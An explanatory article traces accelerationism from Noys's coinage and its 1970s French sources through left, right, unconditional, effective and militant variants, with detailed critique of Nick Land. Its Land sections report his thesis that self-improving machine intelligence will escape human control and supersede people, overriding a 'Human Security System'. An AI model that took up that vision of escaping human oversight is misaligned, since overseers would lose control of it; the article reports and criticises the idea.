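# Accelerationism: the argument for speeding up technology, from the left and the reactionary right to AI policy

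## What does "accelerationism" mean?

Accelerationism is a family of positions in political philosophy and, more recently, in the politics of technology. Its adherents hold that people should intensify the technological and economic changes that capitalism drives, or that nobody can slow them down. The ideas took shape in French philosophy in the early 1970s. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land and a group around him at the University of Warwick pushed them much further. Since about 2010, socialists, opponents of democracy, technology enthusiasts and white-supremacist terrorists have all used the name for conflicting programmes.

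The definition combines two claims, and someone could accept one without the other. The first, that people should intensify these changes, is advice, and it assumes that someone is able to follow it. The second, that nobody can slow the changes down, is a forecast. If the forecast is true, the advice makes little difference, because the process will run at its own pace whatever anyone recommends. Most accelerationist writing contains some of both claims, and much of the disagreement between the variants arises because writers emphasize one and neglect the other.

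### From a novel to a political label

Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967) is set on a colony planet long after the death of Earth. A small band of men has seized control of technology, made itself immortal, and rules everyone else by posing as Hindu gods. According to Open TDM's *The Techno-Deities of Roger Zelazny's "Lord of Light"*, the rulers stay in power by monopolising all but the simplest tools, so that ordinary people take their machines for magic. One man opposes them, and his cause, called "Accelerationism", is to share the technology with everybody.

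In *Malign Velocities*, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys (2014) recalls that he came across Land's writing in the early 1990s, while working on a thesis about the French writer Georges Bataille. At the time he called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism", meaning a cross between the philosophy of Gilles Deleuze and the free-market politics of Margaret Thatcher. When Land's ideas came back into circulation in the 2000s, Noys wanted a more precise critical term and chose "accelerationism". He had read Zelazny's book but forgotten that it used the word, and he attributes the repetition to his unconscious.

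Noys published a post called "Accelerationism" on his blog in October 2008, according to the bibliography on the arts and humanities wiki Monoskop. Most accounts, including *Accelerated Times?*, a summary of his research by his own university, Chichester, date the coinage slightly later, to his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), which supplied the definition that others went on to quote. Noys had in mind three French works of the 1970s, by Deleuze and Félix Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. Karl Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. On Noys's reading, the French writers replied that one should crash through that barrier by turning capitalism against itself. He classed this as an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making matters worse, and summed it up in the phrase "the worse the better".

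Noys meant the label as a criticism, but some of the people he debated it with adopted it. On 14 September 2010 he spoke at a symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, in London, with Mark Fisher, Ray Brassier, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. In May 2013 Srnicek and Williams published a manifesto "for an Accelerationist Politics", in which they used the word as the name of a socialist programme. Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, also describes this change from a term of criticism to one of approval. A 536-page anthology, *#Accelerate*, came out in 2014 and gave the new movement a list of ancestors that included Marx and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. In their *Introduction*, the editors, Mackay and Avanessian, call accelerationism "a political heresy". They describe it as the belief that protest, disruption and critique are all useless against capitalism, and that the only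 radical response is to speed up its tendency to uproot and abstract.

The word then took on more meanings. Srnicek and Williams dropped it from their next book, *Inventing the Future* (2015), while other people were picking it up. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), an essay by a blogger sympathetic to the original idea, describes accelerationism as a "promiscuous term" whose meaning has changed considerably since bloggers first argued about it. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) now defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking in order to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". He concedes that very few accelerationists remain by that definition. He still finds the word used in far-right violence and the corporate world, but neither fits his definition, because neither aims at a postcapitalist future in his sense. The wider definition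 at the head of this section covers more of what people now mean, but it groups together people who would be appalled by the association.

### The main variants

Left accelerationism aims to take over capitalism's technology in order to get beyond capitalism. Its supporters think that the profit motive now holds back the machinery it once produced. Williams, writing in the art journal e-flux in June 2013, proposed that the left repurpose the existing systems of finance, production, logistics and consumption for collective ends. He added that only political action could achieve this, never technological change alone. In *Inventing the Future*, he and Srnicek called for more automation, shorter working hours and a universal basic income.

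Right accelerationism is Land's position. He regards capitalism itself as the accelerating process and wants to free it from political restraint. He later combined this view with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement associated with him and the American blogger Curtis Yarvin. Its supporters want chief executives to run states as if they were companies.

Unconditional accelerationism, often shortened to u/acc, is the view that no politics, left or right, can steer the process. Vincent Garton set it out in a June 2017 essay whose title describes it as "antipraxis", praxis being the philosopher's word for organised political action. Xenogothic, a sympathiser, argues in *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* that people who judge events by old standards of progress ignore how far the process has already changed them. Maya B. Kronic, who edited the 2014 anthology under the name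 Robin Mackay, discussed a difficulty with this kind of view that same year in *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*, an interview with Roc Jiménez de Cisneros. Kronic did not think Land's view that human politics is irrelevant should be dismissed merely because it is disappointing, but observed that theorising about something seems to imply that there is something to be done.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its supporters want to build artificial intelligence and other technology as fast as possible and with little regulation. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose members often urge caution about AI.

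Militant accelerationism is the white-supremacist doctrine of hastening social collapse by violence. What its followers want to accelerate is racial conflict.

| Variant | What should speed up | Toward what end | Who steers | What happens to human beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Technology that capitalism built and now holds back | A society beyond capitalism | Organised collective politics | They work less and govern themselves more fully |
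| Right | Capitalism itself | Nothing outside the process; Land expects machine intelligence to escape human control | Nobody; government's task is to stop interfering | Machines supersede them |
| Unconditional | The same process, which needs no help | None that anyone can choose | Nobody, because nobody can | The process remakes them without their consent |
| Effective | AI and other technology | Growth, and the spread of consciousness through the universe | Companies and markets | They prosper, or other kinds of mind succeed them |
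| Militant | Racial and social conflict | Collapse, then a state for white people only | Small cells and lone attackers | Many die, and the survivors live apart by race |

The third column shows why left and right accelerationists can read the same books and end up as enemies. The left treats acceleration as a means to an end, so it can ask whether acceleration is working. Land recognises no end by which to judge the process. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he writes that the process "grows in order to grow", and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

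### Positive and negative feedback

Most of these positions draw on the idea of feedback from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Feedback occurs when the result of a process influences the process itself.

In negative feedback, a change produces an effect that opposes it. Suppose a room is 10 degrees too cold and a thermostat removes half of the remaining error at every step. The error falls from 10 degrees to 5, 2.5, and 1.25, and after ten steps it is about a hundredth of a degree. An open window will disturb the temperature for a while, but the thermostat will bring it back.

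Positive feedback, in the technical sense, is a loop in which a change produces more of the same change. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent at every step goes to 110, 121 and 133.1, and reaches about 259 after ten steps. The first step adds 10 and the tenth adds nearly 24, although the rule stays the same. Compound interest works like this, and so does a rumour that each hearer passes on to more than one other person.

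Both cases follow one formula. If *x* is the quantity and *k* is the number that multiplies it at each step, then after *n* steps

*x*ₙ = *k*ⁿ · *x*₀

*k* is 0.5 for the thermostat's error and 1.1 for the growing quantity. A disturbance dies away when *k* is below 1 and keeps growing when it is above 1.

Land claims that capitalism is a loop with *k* above 1. Trade pays for industry and industry gives traders more to sell, so each makes the other grow. Political restraints such as taxes, regulation and elections act as the thermostat, pulling the system back toward whatever people find bearable. Land wants to remove these restraints. Left accelerationists want to keep the growth and choose its direction, while unconditional accelerationists doubt that anyone can control it.

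Some accelerationists expect the growth rate itself to rise. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by a fixed 10 percent at each step doubles about every seven steps and reaches about 259 after ten. If the rate instead rises by one point each time, from 10 percent to 11, then 12, the quantity reaches about 386 after ten steps, and the doublings come closer together. The technocapital singularity, the supposed point at which markets and machines improve themselves beyond human control, requires something like this rising rate, because better machines would have to speed up the making of better machines.

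The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that the multiplier stays above 1. A positive feedback loop can run out of what sustains it, as a fire runs out of wood. Steven Shaviro, a critic friendly to some accelerationist ideas, makes a similar point in *No Speed Limit* (2015). He writes that a match has the potential to start a fire, but there will be no fire if nobody strikes it or the wind blows it out. Marx likewise held that every tendency has counteracting factors that can inhibit or reverse it. Anyone who argues that the loop will run away therefore needs to explain what will sustain it.

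### "The worse, the better"

Many people who have heard of accelerationism believe its adherents want life under capitalism to get worse so that the victims will finally revolt. Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, notes that "accelerationist" has become a catch-all label that includes groups attached to the Leninist maxim "worse is better". Shaviro opens his book with a satirical version of this idea from a novel by Lee Konstantinou. In the novel, a school of Marxists is indistinguishable in practice from the most ruthless capitalists, because it helps markets spread worldwide as the precondition of socialism.

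Kronic rejected this reading in the 2014 interview, calling the "acceleration of contradictions" an erroneous view that no contributor to the anthology advocates, and citing Deleuze and Guattari's claim that nothing ever died of contradictions. The philosophers James Trafford and Peter Wolfendale, introducing a special issue of the journal *Angelaki* in 2019, also treated it as a misconception that accelerationism means hastening revolution or sharpening contradictions, and traced both ideas to Noys's phrase "the worse the better". Fisher thought such misunderstandings were why Srnicek and Williams gave up the word. In *Peter Wolfendale's Brief 8-Point Response to Fred Turner's Critique of Accelerationism*, Wolfendale had earlier called it "a severe misreading" of Srnicek and Williams to equate faster technology with the spread of capitalism.

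The objectors are plainly right about left accelerationism. Shorter working hours and a basic income would make people better off immediately, and the programme does not depend on anyone suffering. Land does not fit the misreading either, since he is not waiting for a revolution. Yet Williams accepted Noys's phrase in 2013 and applied it to Land, which shows that the confusion began early, even among people who knew the texts well.

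Kronic's "none" goes too far, though. Armen Avanessian, Kronic's own co-editor, has said that all accelerationist thought rests on the judgement that the contradictions of capitalism must be countered by aggravating them. Shaviro hopes that by exacerbating present conditions "we will finally be able to make them explode". Noys's phrase also had some basis. He reads the French texts of the 1970s as calls to intensify capitalism until it melts down, and in Eurozine's *Apocalypse, Tendency, Crisis* (2010) he criticised writers who wanted to deepen the tendencies that had led to the financial crisis. These writers want to intensify capitalism's power to dissolve old institutions and limits, including its own. Someone can want that without wanting wages to fall or people to go hungry, even if hunger might well result, and the misreading confuses the two.

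"The worse, the better" accurately describes the view of some people, most clearly militant accelerationists. Commentators also called the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek an accelerationist in November 2016, when he told a British television interviewer that he would vote for Donald Trump if he were American. Žižek disliked Trump but thought he was the candidate more likely to break up the political status quo.

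Chinese dissidents have their own version of accelerationism. They call Xi Jinping the "Accelerator-in-Chief", a play on "Architect-in-Chief" of reform, the title state media give Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy to markets. They mean that Xi's authoritarian rule is hastening the end of a Communist Party they consider beyond saving, and that the best course is to let him continue. The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui uses the word in a different sense when he calls Deng "the world's greatest accelerationist", because Deng's reforms sped up China's modernisation.

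## Where did the idea come from?

Later readers traced accelerationism back to Marx and the French philosophers of the 1970s, none of whom called themselves accelerationists. The list in *#Accelerate* opens with Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and runs through Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) and the economist Thorstein Veblen to the feminist Shulamith Firestone. Cunningham points out in *A Marxist heresy?* that Noys gives more weight to the artistic avant-gardes of the early twentieth century. The texts that accelerationists quote most often are two by Marx, a note by Friedrich Nietzsche and three French books of the 1970s. Some of these texts support the later movement much better than others.

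### Marx's vote for free trade

In January 1848 Karl Marx gave a speech, *On the Question of Free Trade*, to the Democratic Association of Brussels. Britain had repealed its Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain, two years earlier, and manufacturers were telling workers that cheap bread would make them better off. Marx spends almost the whole speech denying this. He argues that competition pushes wages toward the bare cost of keeping a worker alive, so cheaper bread lowers wages. He cites hand-loom weavers, whose weekly wage fell from 28 shillings to 5 between 1815 and 1843. In Manchester the number of cotton spinners fell from 1,088 to 448 in twelve years, though the smaller group tended 53,353 more spindles.

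Marx ends his speech on free trade by supporting it "in this revolutionary sense alone": it "hastens the social revolution". He says protective tariffs conserve the existing order, while free trade breaks up old nationalities and pushes the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme.

Land calls this Marx's own "accelerationist fragment", which is a fair description of the argument. Marx recommends a policy that he expects to hurt workers, because he thinks it will bring a faster end to the system that hurts them. Kronic denies that accelerationists want to sharpen contradictions, but Marx did want to in 1848.

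Forty years later, Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels spelled out the reasoning in his 1888 preface to *On the Question of Free Trade*. He argued that steam, electricity and machinery could develop fully only under free trade, and that the faster they developed, the sooner production would outgrow its markets and provoke a revolution. But he did not think free trade was always the fastest route. He recalled telling a Glasgow merchant that America could fight British competition under free trade for 50 years, or shut out British goods for 25 and then compete as an equal. The Americans had chosen the second route, which he compared to paying twopence a mile for an express train instead of a penny for a slow one. By 1888 he thought the tariffs had served their purpose and should go. So someone who wants to speed up capitalism need not oppose every restraint on trade, since some may speed it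 up.

### The "Fragment on Machines"

The "Fragment" is about twenty pages of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx filled in 1857 and 1858 and never published. According to *General Intellect*, an article in the journal Krisis, the manuscript first became effectively available in German in 1953. The Italian workerists, a Marxist current of the 1960s, then shaped how people read the "Fragment", finding in it a forecast that abstract knowledge would become the main productive force.

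Marx's "Fragment on Machines" starts from surplus labour, the part of the working day left after workers have produced the equivalent of their own keep. To enlarge this surplus, capitalists bring in machines that reduce the labour each product needs. As the machines improve, output depends less on the hours people work and more on the science built into the equipment, and the worker becomes a "watchman and regulator" of the process. Marx calls the accumulated social knowledge that now governs production the "general intellect". Yet capitalists continue to measure wealth in labour time, because their profit comes from surplus labour.

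Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth in a 10-hour day, or one yard an hour. With a machine, the same weaver makes 1,000 yards a day, or one every 36 seconds. If prices follow labour time, and we ignore the labour that went into the machine, each yard loses 99 percent of its exchange value just as cloth becomes abundant. Marx expected something like this to happen across the whole economy, until "production based on exchange value breaks down". Capital, he wrote, "works towards its own dissolution". The machines would still be useful when nobody owned them as capital, and people could then reduce necessary work to a minimum and spend the time saved on art, science and their own development.

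Left accelerationists rely on the claim that machinery can outlive capitalism, and Marx's "Fragment" supports it. Marx describes there what capitalists do in pursuit of profit and predicts where it will lead, but he does not urge anyone to speed up the process.

Marx scholars have also criticised the prediction. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, calls it a misconception that Marx held in 1858 because he had not yet worked out concepts such as relative surplus value, and that he overcame in *Capital*. Relative surplus value is the gain that capitalists make when workers' necessities become cheaper. If workers need 6 hours of a 12-hour day to earn their keep, and cheaper food and clothing reduce this to 3, the surplus rises from 6 hours to 9. Reducing the labour needed per product can therefore increase profit instead of destroying it. Marx had noticed the effect in the "Fragment"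 but had not drawn out its consequences. Martin Spence, in *Marx against Marx* (2019), likewise considers the text inconsistent with the main line of Marx's thought. Mechanisation has greatly reduced the labour needed to make cloth over the past century and a half, yet people still buy cloth with wages.

### Nietzsche's note on levelling

Accelerationism got the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche through a French translation. *The strong of the future* (Obsolete Capitalism, 2015) traces it to a note that Nietzsche wrote in the autumn of 1887 and did not publish. His sister and his friend Peter Gast included the note in *The Will to Power*, a book they assembled from his papers after his collapse. Nietzsche's verb was *beschleunigen*, to accelerate. Walter Kaufmann's 1967 English version uses "hasten", but Pierre Klossowski chose *accélérer* in a 1969 book on Nietzsche that he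 dedicated to Deleuze. Three years later the word appeared in *Anti-Oedipus*.

The process in the note is the levelling of European man, in which people are becoming more alike, smaller and weaker in will. Nietzsche says nobody can stop this and one should even speed it up. He wants the levelled population to serve as the base for a stronger, "sovereign" type of human being who will rise above it and create new values.

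Accelerationists can take the form of Nietzsche's reasoning from this note, since he recommends hastening something he despises for the sake of what will follow. But Pasquinelli, in *Code Surplus Value and the Augmented Intellect*, stresses that Nietzsche was writing about the homogenisation of humankind. Reading the process as capitalism is a stretch, though it has some basis in other notes of the same period, which describe a worldwide economic machine that turns people into cogs. Román Aponte (2026), in *Quem são "Os fortes do futuro"?*, concludes that acceleration was only ever a means for Nietzsche and finds in the note a hope of emancipation from the "virtues of the machine". That reading is hard to reconcile with the order of rank that Nietzsche explicitly demands. He wanted a new aristocracy, which is also a difficulty for socialists who cite the note.

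### Codes and flows in *Anti-Oedipus*

In May 1968, student protests in Paris grew into a general strike of millions of workers. Employers and the government offered wage rises, President de Gaulle called an election, and his party won it by a landslide in June. Many on the French left blamed the Communist Party and the unions for settling. Deleuze and his co-author Guattari, a psychoanalyst and political activist, thought the movement's failure also raised a question about desire, namely why people so often cling to the arrangements that oppress them. Lyotard and Baudrillard, who taught at Nanterre, the campus outside Paris where the protests began, took up the same question in the following years.

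Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) treats a society as a way of managing flows of goods, money, land, workers and sexual desire. A code is a customary rule that ties a flow to a fixed place or meaning, such as a rule about whom a person can marry, who may farm a field or what someone must give in return for a gift. They argue that in the oldest societies, kinship and land hold the codes in place. The despotic state then lays a single code over all the local ones, under which everything comes from the ruler and people owe everything to him.

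Private property, money and trade wear these codes away. A family that can sell its field no longer owes the duties that once came with the land. Deleuze and Guattari call this loosening of fixed customs, places and roles deterritorialization, and the loosening of codes in particular decoding. The state responds by inventing new rules for the flows that have escaped the old ones.

Decoding alone did not produce capitalism. Rome had private land, great fortunes, commodity production and dispossessed producers, but it developed a slave economy. Feudal Europe had markets, towns and wage contracts, which often strengthened feudal power. Capitalism began only when decoded flows of money and labour met, so that people with money to invest found workers with nothing to sell but their labour. Deleuze and Guattari call this meeting an accident: "The only universal history is the history of contingency."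 Accelerationists who cite them for the view that capitalism was bound to arrive, or is bound to reach a particular end, have to ignore that sentence.

Once capitalism exists, it depends on decoding. Buyers and sellers need only agree on a price, whatever their religion or rank. But what capitalism loosens, it then fixes in a new form, a process Deleuze and Guattari call reterritorialization. Vincent Le, a philosopher who has written on their influence on Land, illustrates the cycle with food and sex. Custom once tied sex to marriage, and eating to sustenance and the calendar of feasts and fasts. The market dissolves those ties and makes both available to anyone who can pay. It then fixes them again as commodities, such as a branded diet or a dating subscription, each with its own type of customer and new desires to satisfy. When the product loses its appeal, the cycle starts again.

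The same thing happens in politics. In his seminar on the book, Deleuze described capitalism as a system of axioms, or basic rules, to which its managers can always add. When nineteenth-century workers organised, the managers first resisted, then added rules that recognised the working class and its unions, and capitalism carried on. He called the moment ambiguous because the workers had won something real, but their victory had also repaired the system.

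Land identifies reterritorialization with negative feedback, the kind a thermostat uses. In *Anti-Oedipus*, however, reterritorialization is part of how capitalism itself works. If so, removing taxes and elections would leave much of the negative feedback in place. Shaviro makes this point against Land in *No Speed Limit*, writing that he "simply ignores" this side of the account.

### Is "accelerate the process" a recommendation?

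The most quoted passage in accelerationism closes Deleuze and Guattari's section on capitalism. They ask which path, if any, is revolutionary. Samir Amin, an Egyptian-French Marxist economist, had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, and Deleuze and Guattari ask whether this revives a fascist economic policy. They suggest that perhaps one should go the opposite way, further into the market's movement of decoding and deterritorialization, since the flows may not yet be loose enough. They conclude that the point is to go further and "accelerate the process", and that "we haven't seen anything yet".

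Land writes that Deleuze and Guattari "recommended" acceleration, but the passage is more tentative, with four questions and a "perhaps" before anything like an instruction. Shaviro thinks that readers have taken it out of context and that Deleuze and Guattari meant it partly as a provocation aimed at Amin. He adds that three years later the Khmer Rouge did cut Cambodia off from the world, with calamitous results, which gives their worry about withdrawal some force. He does not blame Amin for this, and he considers the later opening of poor countries to the market a disaster for many of them.

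The last sentence leans toward advice, so the passage is more than a question, but the advice is narrower than speeding up capitalism. Deleuze and Guattari want to push the loosening further "from the viewpoint of a theory and a practice of a highly schizophrenic character". By schizophrenic they mean a flow of desire that escapes every code, including the code of the commodity, rather than the illness as such. Capitalism always stops short of that point. Near the end of the book they write that their method has no political programme to offer, and in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) they warn against tearing down every fixed structure at once, which can end in collapse or death. None of this implies a programme of growth or of freeing companies from regulation.

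### Lyotard and Baudrillard

Lyotard spent more than a decade in small revolutionary Marxist groups before writing *Libidinal Economy* (1974), which broke violently with them. He held that every economic system is also an arrangement of desire, and that there is no pure desire outside capitalism to be freed. He therefore thought critics who spoke for the alienated worker were mourning a natural, whole person who never existed. This led to his most notorious claim, for which he invited readers to spit on him. The English unemployed, he wrote, did not become factory workers merely to survive. They "enjoyed the decomposition of their personal identity", the break-up of their families and villages, and the anonymity of the new suburbs and pubs.

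Lyotard's claim goes further than anything in *Anti-Oedipus*. A modest version is plausible, because some people surely were glad to leave the village and its supervision. As a general account of industrialisation, it is very hard to reconcile with the mills that Marx described in 1848, where owners fined workers for sitting down, whispering or laughing and set the factory clock forward to catch them late. Lyotard made the claim to shock, and he later called the work his "evil book". He is a forerunner of the accelerationists who celebrate the uprooting for its own sake, but not of those who want a different society afterwards, because he abandoned the hope of one.

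Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) starts from the view that production no longer anchors capitalism. Money, images and signs now refer only to one another, so a revolution in the factories would attack the wrong target. Baudrillard also thought that a system becomes more fragile as it nears perfect operation, and that the only strategy left was to push things to the limit, where they would reverse and collapse. His model was the gift that the receiver cannot return. The system keeps people in its debt by giving them jobs, wages and security, and the only reply it cannot match is a death offered in defiance. The push to the limit brings him close to accelerationism, but he wanted the system to collapse under a challenge it could not answer, and he had no interest in faster technology or in putting machines to better use.

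### Does capitalism supply its own cure?

Noys objects that all three books make capitalism the remedy for itself. In a passage of *Malign Velocities* that Román Aponte quotes, Noys complains that acceleration has replaced struggle as the route to a just society. He also thinks that accelerationists read Marx selectively, favouring *The Communist Manifesto*, where Marx marvelled at what capitalism had built, over *Capital*, where he stressed how hard it is to escape.

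Defenders can reply that Marx expected capitalism to create the means of its replacement. *No Speed Limit* quotes his statement that at a certain stage property relations turn into "fetters" on the productive forces they once developed, and that an era of social revolution then begins. Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* (2014) says the revived interest in Deleuze and Guattari is based on this view of Marx, as someone who hated exploitation but thought capitalism's benefits prepared the ground for its dissolution.

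The reply answers anyone who says that a Marxist must reject capitalist technology, but it does not answer Noys, because creating the means to replace capitalism is different from replacing it. Marx expected people to do that, and in the same notebook as the "Fragment" he writes that the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their surplus labour. Shaviro agrees that anyone who waits for the contradictions to resolve themselves will wait forever. He argues that crises can even renew the system, as when the American government rescued the banks after 2008 and they resumed the practices that had caused the crash.

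Deleuze and Guattari are less exposed to the objection than Lyotard or Baudrillard, since they describe in detail how capitalism repairs itself, but they are vaguer about who would stop the repairs. Marx's free-trade speech contains a more concrete example. Marx says English workers sided with the manufacturers against the landlords over the Corn Laws so that they would have only one enemy left. The landlords took revenge by helping the workers pass the Ten Hours' Bill, which shortened the factory day and had been a workers' demand for thirty years.

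## What did Nick Land claim about capital and machines?

Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market. Nick Land thought it did, and that it ended with machines replacing people. The philosopher Vincent Le, in an Aeon essay that QOSHE reposted as *The no-human future* (2026), writes that around 1988 Land still wanted an insurrection against capitalism. The media theorist McKenzie Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, quotes him calling in the same decade for a radical international socialism that would dissolve nations. By 1993 he thought that capitalism's inventions would do more than any revolutionary to humble human beings. Le believes Land wanted to stop people treating themselves as the centre of reality in both periods.

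### The Warwick group

In the spring of 1994 Land, then a philosophy lecturer at Warwick, gave a talk called "Meltdown" at the Virtual Futures conference. He spoke at ten in the morning to an audience worn out by a rave the night before, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), which RealClearBooks reposted from a New Yorker profile. The next year he and Sadie Plant, a philosopher who wrote about women and computers, set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru. Plant led it at first, according to the notes in *Collasso* (2017), an Italian translation of "Meltdown". She soon gave up her post at Warwick, and Land became the dominant figure.

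The members included Mark Fisher, later a well-known cultural critic; Iain Hamilton Grant, who had translated Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* into English; Robin Mackay, now Maya B. Kronic; and Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9. They took their ideas from cybernetics, William Gibson's cyberpunk novels and films such as *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. They also listened to jungle, a fast dance music made from chopped-up drum recordings and often samples of the same films, and they tried to write in the same way. Mackay and Avanessian remark that these writers sided with the Terminator against the humans. A 1996 Ccru text says it has no demands, no strategy and no hopes.

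Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, and the university denied any connection with the Ccru. The group carried on from a flat in nearby Leamington Spa and became increasingly absorbed in numerology and the occult. Kronic, who left around then, remembers it as "quasi-cultish". Grant says its later excesses drove several members into mental breakdown. Land himself had a breakdown after long amphetamine abuse, and by the early 2000s the Ccru had faded away. He later moved to Shanghai and took up anti-democratic politics. Most of his readers today know the Warwick texts from *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection that Kronic edited with the philosopher Ray Brassier. Its first edition had 1,000 copies.

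### The argument in five steps

"Meltdown" mixes claims about the economy with scenes from an imaginary cyberpunk Los Angeles, and Land never listed the main points of his theory. Readers can reconstruct such a list with the help of two later essays, "Teleoplexy" (2014) and the "Quick-and-Dirty Introduction" (2017).

1. Commerce and industry drive each other in a runaway loop. In *Teleoplexy*, which Urbanomic published in the *#Accelerate* anthology, Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who held that people grow richer by a roundabout route, consuming less now so that they can build better tools. Suppose a fisherman catches four fish a day by hand, eats three and dries one. After nine days he has three days' food in store, and he spends those three days making a net. If the net brings in ten fish a day, he can save the next nine fish in less than two days and start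 on a boat. Each tool shortens the wait for the next. Land concludes that saving and invention are one process, which he calls "techonomic".

2. The loop has no purpose outside itself. People usually justify machines by what the machines let them do. But an owner with competitors has to put much of the profit back into equipment, and the point of the equipment becomes the purchase of more equipment. Critics of modern life have long complained that means have turned into ends. Land accepts their description and drops the complaint. "Teleoplexy" is his word for purpose that has become twisted in this way.

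3. Markets process information, and Land counts that as a kind of intelligence. Suppose frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop. The price rises, roasters in Hamburg change their blends, and farmers in Vietnam plant more trees, though few of them have heard about the frost. Prices also contain forecasts, because an investor pays today for what a company may earn in ten years. No single person does this reckoning.

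4. The intelligence moves into machines. Employers see a machine as a substitute for wages, so they have a reason to buy one whenever it does a job more cheaply, and the jobs include those of traders and engineers. Land, in *Meltdown*, expected the breakthrough to come from "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, while programs built from hand-written rules would stay "caged". That was a good guess for 1994. In "Teleoplexy" the process ends when prices steer investment into machines that copy and improve themselves. This is the technocapital singularity.

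5. Human beings are a temporary host. In "Meltdown" capital keeps its human features only "as a symptom of underdevelopment", and man is a "problem, drag". Land gives the name "Human Security System" to the governments and traditions that try to keep people in charge, and he expects them to fail.

Much of the first three steps is ordinary economics. Economists of very different politics accept that investment raises output and that prices carry information. The argument is harder to defend when Land treats the information in prices as an intelligence with a goal. A market has no single aim. It supplies what people with money will pay for, and some will pay extra for a human nurse or hand-made furniture. Land needs a further claim, that competition selects whatever makes production grow fastest, so that companies that automate will outgrow those that do not.

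That is plausible for many industries, but companies still have to sell to someone. As long as people are the buyers and owners, their wants will steer production to some extent, and the last step of Land's argument fails. His argument therefore needs machines to become owners as well as tools, but he says little about how this could happen. He comes closest in *Teleoplexy*, where he points out that the law already recognises companies as persons and predicts that outdated ideas of ownership will hide how independent automated capital has become.

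### What he left out of Deleuze and Guattari

Shaviro complains that Land ignores reterritorialization, the process by which capitalism fixes back in place what it has loosened. This is a little too strong, since "Meltdown" mentions a system of consumer control that sustains capital. But Land presents such controls as remnants of an early stage that capital will shed.

Mark Fisher made the fullest case against this change in "Terminator vs Avatar", an essay dated 2012 that Mackay and Avanessian included in their anthology. Fisher admired Land, calling him "our Nietzsche", and thought Land's rewriting of Deleuze and Guattari was in many ways better than the original. But he called the change "fatal". He thought capitalism would stop being capitalism without improvised versions of the old customs, so it could not eventually discard its human face.

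Wark describes Land's project as Deleuze and Guattari without vitalism, the belief in a creative force of life. Land replaced vitalism with the death drive, Freud's name for a pull in living things toward an inanimate state. In his writing, capital takes over this drive, and Wark concludes that capital becomes the only agent and accelerates extinction. Williams notes in his e-flux essay that Land wanted deterritorialization to be absolute, while Deleuze and Guattari had urged caution.

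### Hyperstition

Land coined "hyperstition" in 1995 by combining "hyper" and "superstition". He defined it as an idea that helps make itself true because people believe it and act on it, unlike a superstition, which he defined as merely a false belief.

Money is a good example, since a currency is useful only if people expect others to accept it. Bitcoin began as software that nobody was obliged to value. Some people came to believe it would be worth something, so they bought it and the price rose. The higher price attracted miners, who supply computing power to check transactions and receive new coins in return. The added computing power made the network harder to attack, which gave the next buyer a better reason to believe in it. 421's *Nick Land* quotes Land's book on Bitcoin, *Crypto-Current*, where he argues that people who exploit Bitcoin's economic opportunities automatically reinforce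 its technical operation.

A share price can work in the same way. A company that needs $200 million for a factory has to issue 20 million new shares if each sells for $10. If an exciting story about the factory raises the price to $20, the company needs to issue only 10 million, so the story has made the factory easier to build.

These examples also show that self-fulfilling ideas only affect outcomes that depend on what people expect. Belief can get a factory funded, but it cannot make a faulty design work, and plenty of currencies with fervent supporters have become worthless. Land went further, calling the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources, in a passage that Fisher quotes. This is the plot of *The Terminator*. Ordinary cause and effect is enough to explain the examples, because investors' expectations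 concern the future but exist in the present.

Hyperstition also makes it hard to tell when Land is forecasting and when he is recruiting. If readers of "Meltdown" build the machines it describes, that does not prove the machines were inevitable. *Acceleratonism as Will and Representation*, an essay critical of both left and right accelerationism, argues more broadly that relying on such fictions leaves both with "an aestheticized politics of will", which is fundamentally irrational. This criticism applies more to "Meltdown" than to "Teleoplexy", where Land at least asks how to measure the process.

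### How well has the theory held up?

"Meltdown" gives a series of dates at which history passes into a faster phase: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256 years, then 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each is half the one before, so if *n* counts the gaps since 1500, the date is

*t*ₙ = 2012 − 512/2ⁿ

The dates get closer together as *n* grows and never pass 2012. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, with infinitely many phases in a finite time. Land may have meant the series partly as science fiction, but as a forecast it failed, because 2012 passed without a meltdown. "Teleoplexy", published two years later, contains no dates.

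Fisher thought the failure was not only one of timing. The future that arrived had Apple computers, advertised with "kitschy-cutesy pop", and people more preoccupied with themselves than ever. He argued that near-monopolies such as Microsoft and Wal-Mart make capitalism an "anti-market" in which "a simulation of innovation" hides stagnation. There was economic support for this, as output per worker in rich countries grew more slowly in the decades after the early 1970s than in the decades before.

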